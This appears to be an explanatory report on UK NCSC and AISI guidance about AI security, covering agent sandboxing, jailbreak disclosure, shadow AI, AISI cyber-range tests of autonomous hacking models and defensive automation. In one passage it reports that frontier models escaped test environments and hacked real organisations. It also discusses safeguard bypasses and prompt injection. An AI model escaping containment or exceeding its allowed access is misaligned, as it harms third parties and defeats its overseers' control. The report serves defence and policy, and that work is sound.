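The NCSC went into more technical detail in a post of 20 August, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the post is mainly for organisations whose agents have a lot of autonomy. The NCSC advises them to always run agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. It gives a four-level scale for network access, from no restrictions to no outside connection, where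 the model runs locally.

Other advice deals with problems that older software doesn't have. During a long task, the agent's software may compress earlier text to save space and lose an important restriction, so the operator may need to repeat that restriction. An agent can use a password without seeing it if a separate program adds the password to each request. Staff should be able to stop an agent in an emergency by cutting both its network access and its connection to the model.

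An organisation that followed the May guidance strictly would seldom need the toughest measures in the August post. The NCSC seems to have accepted that some organisations will give agents more freedom than it recommends. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that forthcoming formal guidance will replace the August advice. All of this guidance is voluntary.

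### Reporting ways round a model's safeguards

The 2023 Guidelines ask providers to let security researchers look for vulnerabilities and report them. In early September 2025, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, that considered how to extend this to safeguard bypasses, often called jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. The post appeared during the two-year gap in the earlier list of main posts.

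The NCSC and AISI saw promise in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* mentions new programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic. The blog post suggests principles for running such programmes. According to Professional Security, the principles build on the NCSC's research and AISI's experience judging a public contest in attacking AI agents.

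A year later, the reporting system still had serious gaps. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about the jailbreaks they find, even though companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Both work at AI safety research organisations, so they have a stake in the matter as well as knowledge of it.

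### Organisations that only use AI tools

An organisation that doesn't build AI systems can skip most of this guidance, but it still has to decide how its staff may use other companies' tools. In March 2023 the NCSC advised keeping sensitive information out of queries to public LLMs. On 7 September 2026 it wrote about "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without their employer's approval. It cited a finding from Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. Neowin's *Shadow AI use by UK employees saves billions* gives the sample as 2,003 employees, surveyed in October 2025. Microsoft commissioned the survey and benefits from concern about unapproved tools because it sells AI tools to employers, but even half the reported figure would be a large share of employees.

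The risk has grown since 2023 because some of these tools can now take actions. An attacker who takes over an employee's unapproved agent gets whatever access the agent had. Even so, the NCSC doesn't recommend a ban. David Chismon says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". He wants them to talk openly with staff about which tools they want and to set clear limits. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* quotes the NCSC as saying that staff will keep turning to new services where security policies "cannot meet business needs". A sensible employer would therefore offer an approved tool that does the job and a short list of the information that must not be entered into any other tool.

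### Whether organisations follow the advice

According to the NCSC's slides, between 83% and 90% of respondents to the consultation supported each principle, but the slides don't include figures for how many have adopted them.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all contributed to the 2023 Guidelines. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that all three have said their models escaped from test environments in 2026 and hacked real organisations or websites. Security experts said that the test environments lacked technical controls and outside monitoring, and CISA and the US National Security Agency have since issued voluntary guidance on both. The 2023 Guidelines recommend access controls and separate environments in research as well as in finished products. They were written more to keep attackers out than to keep models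 in, so the companies may have technically complied with them. Even so, it is a poor sign that firms with so much money and expertise lacked basic protections.

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, announces that ministers will explore stronger protections against AI risks through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules. These could include reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. The government hasn't settled the details, and the announcement doesn't propose making the 2023 Guidelines or the code of practice compulsory.

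## Defending an organisation against attackers who use AI

In March 2023, David C and Paul J judged that there was a "low risk" of unskilled attackers writing highly capable malware with LLMs, because the models' answers sounded convincing but were often partly wrong. LLMs therefore mostly helped experts, who could check the answers. But experts would find it quicker to write complex malware from scratch than to correct a model's mistakes. The two officials expected this to change as LLMs improved. They also noted that the company running the LLM would probably keep a record of an attacker's queries.

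Both obstacles are smaller now. An AI agent can check its own work by trying it on the target, so the attacker needs less skill to spot mistakes. And if the attacker downloads an open model and runs it privately, the model's developer doesn't see the queries.

In its intelligence assessments, the NCSC gave AI a bigger role from the start. In January 2024 it judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing methods such as researching targets and tricking people. In May 2025 the NCSC thought it "highly likely" (roughly an 80 to 90 per cent chance) that the spread of AI tools would let a wider range of attackers break into networks. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the AI chapter of the NCSC's annual review, describes AI as already beginning to reshape the threat, though unlikely to change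 what attackers want.

### AISI's 32-step company network

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The model starts with access to the network and has to string the steps together without help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

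In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had also solved "Cooling Tower", a range focused on industrial control systems.

Both networks were easy targets because they had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alert. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

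AISI uses a separate set of shorter exercises to measure how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The exact rate is uncertain because the estimates for long tasks rest on only six exercises of eight hours or more. The two newest models solved nearly all of those six, so AISI was also running out of hard tasks.

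### The harder range

The next range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and that the NCSC helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research divisions, and its machines have automated protection. The model had to obtain the scrambled form of the research division's administrator password.

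AISI deliberately left a route for the model to find in earlier ranges, but not this time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) nevertheless reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. The table compares their results with those on the older ranges.

| Model | Range | Runs solved | Median cost per solve | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 (average 16 of 32 steps) | – | – |
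| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (average 22 steps) | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

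Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78% at the 95% confidence level, still very high. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the figures news reports often gave, 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, come from the single best run.

The way the models got in surprised AISI more than their scores did. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before. It had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time.

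AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would not get the same help. The simulated network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Its software lacked the latest updates, and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it didn't work well with the simulation. However, Zorz notes that AISI thought a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

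Two other limits of the test are directly relevant to the NCSC's advice. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, and no security team watched the network. The test therefore can't show whether a well-maintained boundary with the internet would have stopped the models, or whether a security team would have caught them. The NCSC now puts the most emphasis on guarding that boundary and watching for intruders, and the evidence for these measures has to come from real attacks. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside it.

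### What the NCSC saw in real attacks

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates. But Martin reported that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks by late September. Officials still hadn't seen one on 3 November, when the NCSC launched its annual review, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

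Three weeks later, the NCSC post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, by Chismon, Kris B and Ellen T, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a model choose and run ordinary hacking tools. Their makers originally meant them for authorised security testing. The agents searched for weaknesses in organisations' internet-facing systems and tried to exploit them in quick succession. Some services went down and some attackers gained a foothold for further attacks, according to an extract from the post quoted in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026).

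The November report seems to contradict the two earlier ones, but all three can be true. The earlier statements compared attacks with the large number of newly discovered vulnerabilities. The November post was about attacks that involve AI, which could multiply from a small base without much change in the total. However, the word "marked" doesn't specify the size of the increase. Defenders can also easily detect the frameworks, so the NCSC may be hearing mostly about the clumsier attackers.

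These attacks were much less sophisticated than what AISI saw in Zero Energy. None of the weaknesses was new, and the agents' tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. But the authors wrote that attackers could now work faster, more persistently and more cheaply. The first clear change in 2026 was that ordinary attacks became cheap enough to try on everyone, whereas the fear in 2023 had been that beginners would acquire experts' tools.

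More capable attacks may follow when open models catch up with frontier models. AISI estimates that open models trail in cyber skills by four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so that gap would put an open equivalent between March and June 2027. The NCSC forecasts that comparable capability will likely reach open models during 2027, according to KBY Technologies. AISI cautioned that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps, so the March to June date is less certain than the NCSC's.

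### How the NCSC's forecasts have fared

| Forecast | Made | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More convincing phishing and a "low risk" of unskilled attackers writing highly capable malware, in the near term | March 2023 | The reported 2026 attacks used common tools, so they don't refute it |
| AI will "almost certainly" raise the volume and impact of attacks within two years | January 2024 | Hard to score, because an increase of any size would count |
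| AI tools will "highly likely" give more attackers the ability to break in | May 2025 | Supported by the November 2026 post |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027 | May 2025 | Looks weaker, since models managed something close to this in a range without defenders |
| AI-enabled attacks likely to grow while automated defence lags | September 2026 | Supported, though the rise may already have begun |
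| A "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months | November 2026 | Too early to judge |
| AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years | November 2026 | Open until late 2028 |

The last forecast comes from the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a news item that attributes organisations' exposure to "tech on the cheap". The NCSC has been right about the direction of change, but few of these forecasts were specific enough to be clearly proved wrong. The exception is the forecast about fully automated attacks, which is also the most likely to prove wrong. In its December post, the NCSC warned that any organisation's risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely out of date, and that warning also covers its own May 2025 assessment. A newer NCSC assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, looks ahead to 2028.

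### What to do, in order

The steps below combine the advice in the posts of 24 November and 1 December. The example is the recruitment firm again, this time as a target.

1. Reduce what the internet can reach. The firm's job adverts and its form for uploading CVs have to be public. The page where staff manage the CV database doesn't, and the NCSC suggests putting such systems behind a company login or a VPN (a private connection for staff). If the firm can't scan, patch or monitor an old internet-facing system, it should replace it or take it offline, and until then assume that an attacker may already be inside. KBY Technologies recommends starting with a list of every reachable service and a named owner for each.

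2. Patch whatever remains "within hours (rather than days)". Few small firms can do this for everything they own, which is one reason to shrink the list first. A rushed patch can also break a working system, so the firm needs a way to go back to the previous version.

3. Find stray keys and unprotected interfaces. A key is a secret code that one program uses to prove its identity to another, and developers sometimes leave one in public code. An unprotected interface answers anyone who sends it a request. The November post warns that agents can find in minutes what might once have gone unnoticed for years. When AI companies' models reached real systems during tests last summer, most got in by basic means of this kind, including exposed credentials, according to Martin. If the firm finds a stray key it should cancel it, because deleting the file doesn't help if someone has already copied it.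 For people's accounts, the NCSC recommends passkeys, or multi-factor authentication where passkeys aren't available.

4. Prepare to detect attacks and respond. The firm should monitor its exposed systems continuously, keep backups it has tested, and practise isolating a machine. Noisy attackers give defenders a chance, though the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier. Speed matters here too. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours in Zero Energy, so a team that checks its alerts every hour might have had several chances to step in, but an attack that began on a Friday evening could be over before anyone at the recruitment firm came back to work.

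Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, singled out the first and last of these as the imperative for all organisations in late November.

According to Martin, the NCSC says that best practice can prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen up to November 2026. But Zero Energy followed many standard practices and the models still took it over, so an organisation can't count on the same advice being enough once attackers have models as good as GPT-6.2 Astra. The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into a proportion of British company networks, though it doesn't treat the Zero Energy result as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". It is most worried about networks that don't meet Cyber Essentials, its scheme of basic protections, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework.

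### Why defenders can't automate as freely

In his post of 21 September, Chismon explained why he thought it would be harder than it sounds for an organisation to defend itself with AI agents, as it might reasonably want to do if attackers have them. Defenders lack a clear signal of success, and they work on the live systems they are trying to protect. An attacker can try again after a failed attempt, but a defender whose patch takes down the VPN, or whose firewall rule blocks a business function, has caused the kind of disruption they were supposed to prevent.

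Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He wrote that although board members "can’t shout at an attacker over the phone", some would see little difference between an outage caused by an attacker and one caused by a clumsy defender.

His argument fits some kinds of defensive work better than others. A software maker can test a patch before releasing it and get a fairly clear answer. According to Martin, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that AI was helping people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. It is harder for an organisation to install all those patches on systems that its staff are using.

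The NCSC had sounded more hopeful in the spring. According to AISI's summary, the joint NCSC and AISI post explained how organisations could lay foundations to "help retain a defender advantage", and covered automated response as one of three uses of AI. In September, Chismon told organisations that they couldn't wait for agentic defence to protect them and should keep improving their security "the traditional way". He didn't reject automation, and the two posts are compatible, but someone who read only the spring post might have expected usable products sooner.

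### Two actions under the five criteria

Chismon's post gives defenders five criteria for judging the risk of automating an action: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table applies these criteria, in their ordinary sense, to a task he considers low-risk and to one of his examples of what can go wrong.

| Criterion | Summarising threat reports for an analyst | Changing a live firewall rule |
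|---|---|---|
| Reach: how much the action affects | One document and its readers | Every system and user whose traffic the rule covers |
| Impact: how bad a mistake would be | The analyst misses a threat or wastes time | Staff lose a service, or an attacker gets through |
| Criticality: how important the affected systems are | It touches no live system | Low on a test network, very high in a hospital |
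| Predictability: how well anyone can foresee the result | The model may leave things out, but the analyst can check the original | The rule does what it specifies, but few organisations know everything that depends on a connection |
| Reversibility: how easily someone can undo it | Correct the summary | Restore the rule in seconds, though not the lost work or stolen data |

An organisation could let a model summarise threat reports today, but the model should have no tools, because the reports come from outside and may contain a prompt injection.

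The firewall rule does badly on reach and impact, and its criticality depends on where the firewall is. The criteria can also help a team design a safer version of the same action. For example, an agent could be allowed to block only a single outside address, for at most an hour, and never one on a list of essential partners. This would limit the reach and the damage, and a mistaken block would end by itself even if nobody noticed it. The agent could propose anything broader for a person to approve. Attackers' agents can keep working while approval is pending, so the organisation would also have to decide who can give it overnight.

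### Cyber Shield and the October research agenda

The NCSC is nevertheless planning automated cyber defence for the whole UK. Futurescot reports that the NCSC is developing the project, Cyber Shield, with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to find and respond to cyber risks. According to Martin, AI agents would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical national infrastructure, where a botched fix would be among the most harmful.

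An obvious doubt about Cyber Shield is that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to use, as the NCSC's Chismon acknowledges. He proposes starting with low-risk tasks and researching the problem. Finding weaknesses is much safer for an agent than fixing them on a live network, so Cyber Shield could be useful long before anyone trusts it with repairs.

In September the NCSC promised a research agenda on AI for cyber defence as part of this effort. In October Paul J and Brad A introduced the AI chapter of the agency's list of research problems, and this chapter appears to be the promised agenda. In it, the NCSC invites outside researchers to work on questions it hasn't been able to answer alone. The riskier half of Cyber Shield will probably have to wait until some of those questions are answered.
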